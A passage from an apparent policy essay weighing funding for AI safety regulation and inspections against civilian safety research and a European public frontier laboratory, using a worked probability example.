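If both improvements cost the same, improving whichever chance is lower does far more good, but their costs often differ. Suppose that, in the first row, the money that would raise *p* by five points would raise *q* by only half a point, because governments refuse to cooperate. Spending it on enforcement would raise the chance of success to 8.4 per cent, while spending it on research would raise it to 8.5 per cent. Research would then be a slightly better use of the money, even though methods are plentiful.

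Limits and inspections are therefore the better investment when companies are skipping precautions that already work and a government is ready to act. A modest sum can then pay for drafting a law, training inspectors or running a trial inspection. The change of control in the US Congress in January 2027 may create such an opportunity.

Civilian research is the better investment when nobody knows how to do what a law would require, when researchers can test an answer without a frontier model, and when the lab mostly hires people who would not otherwise work on safety. It also makes sense for a donor or a small country with no influence over Washington or Beijing, since either can start a lab without anyone else's permission.

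A public laboratory that tries to match the leading companies meets neither set of conditions. It would need at least tens of billions of euros a year, and unless it came with limits on the other developers, it would add another competitor to the race. Europe might still pay for one so that its hospitals and tax offices could keep working if a foreign supplier cut them off. In that case, ministers should compare the cost with the cost of guaranteed access and open-weight backups, and count it as spending on independence.
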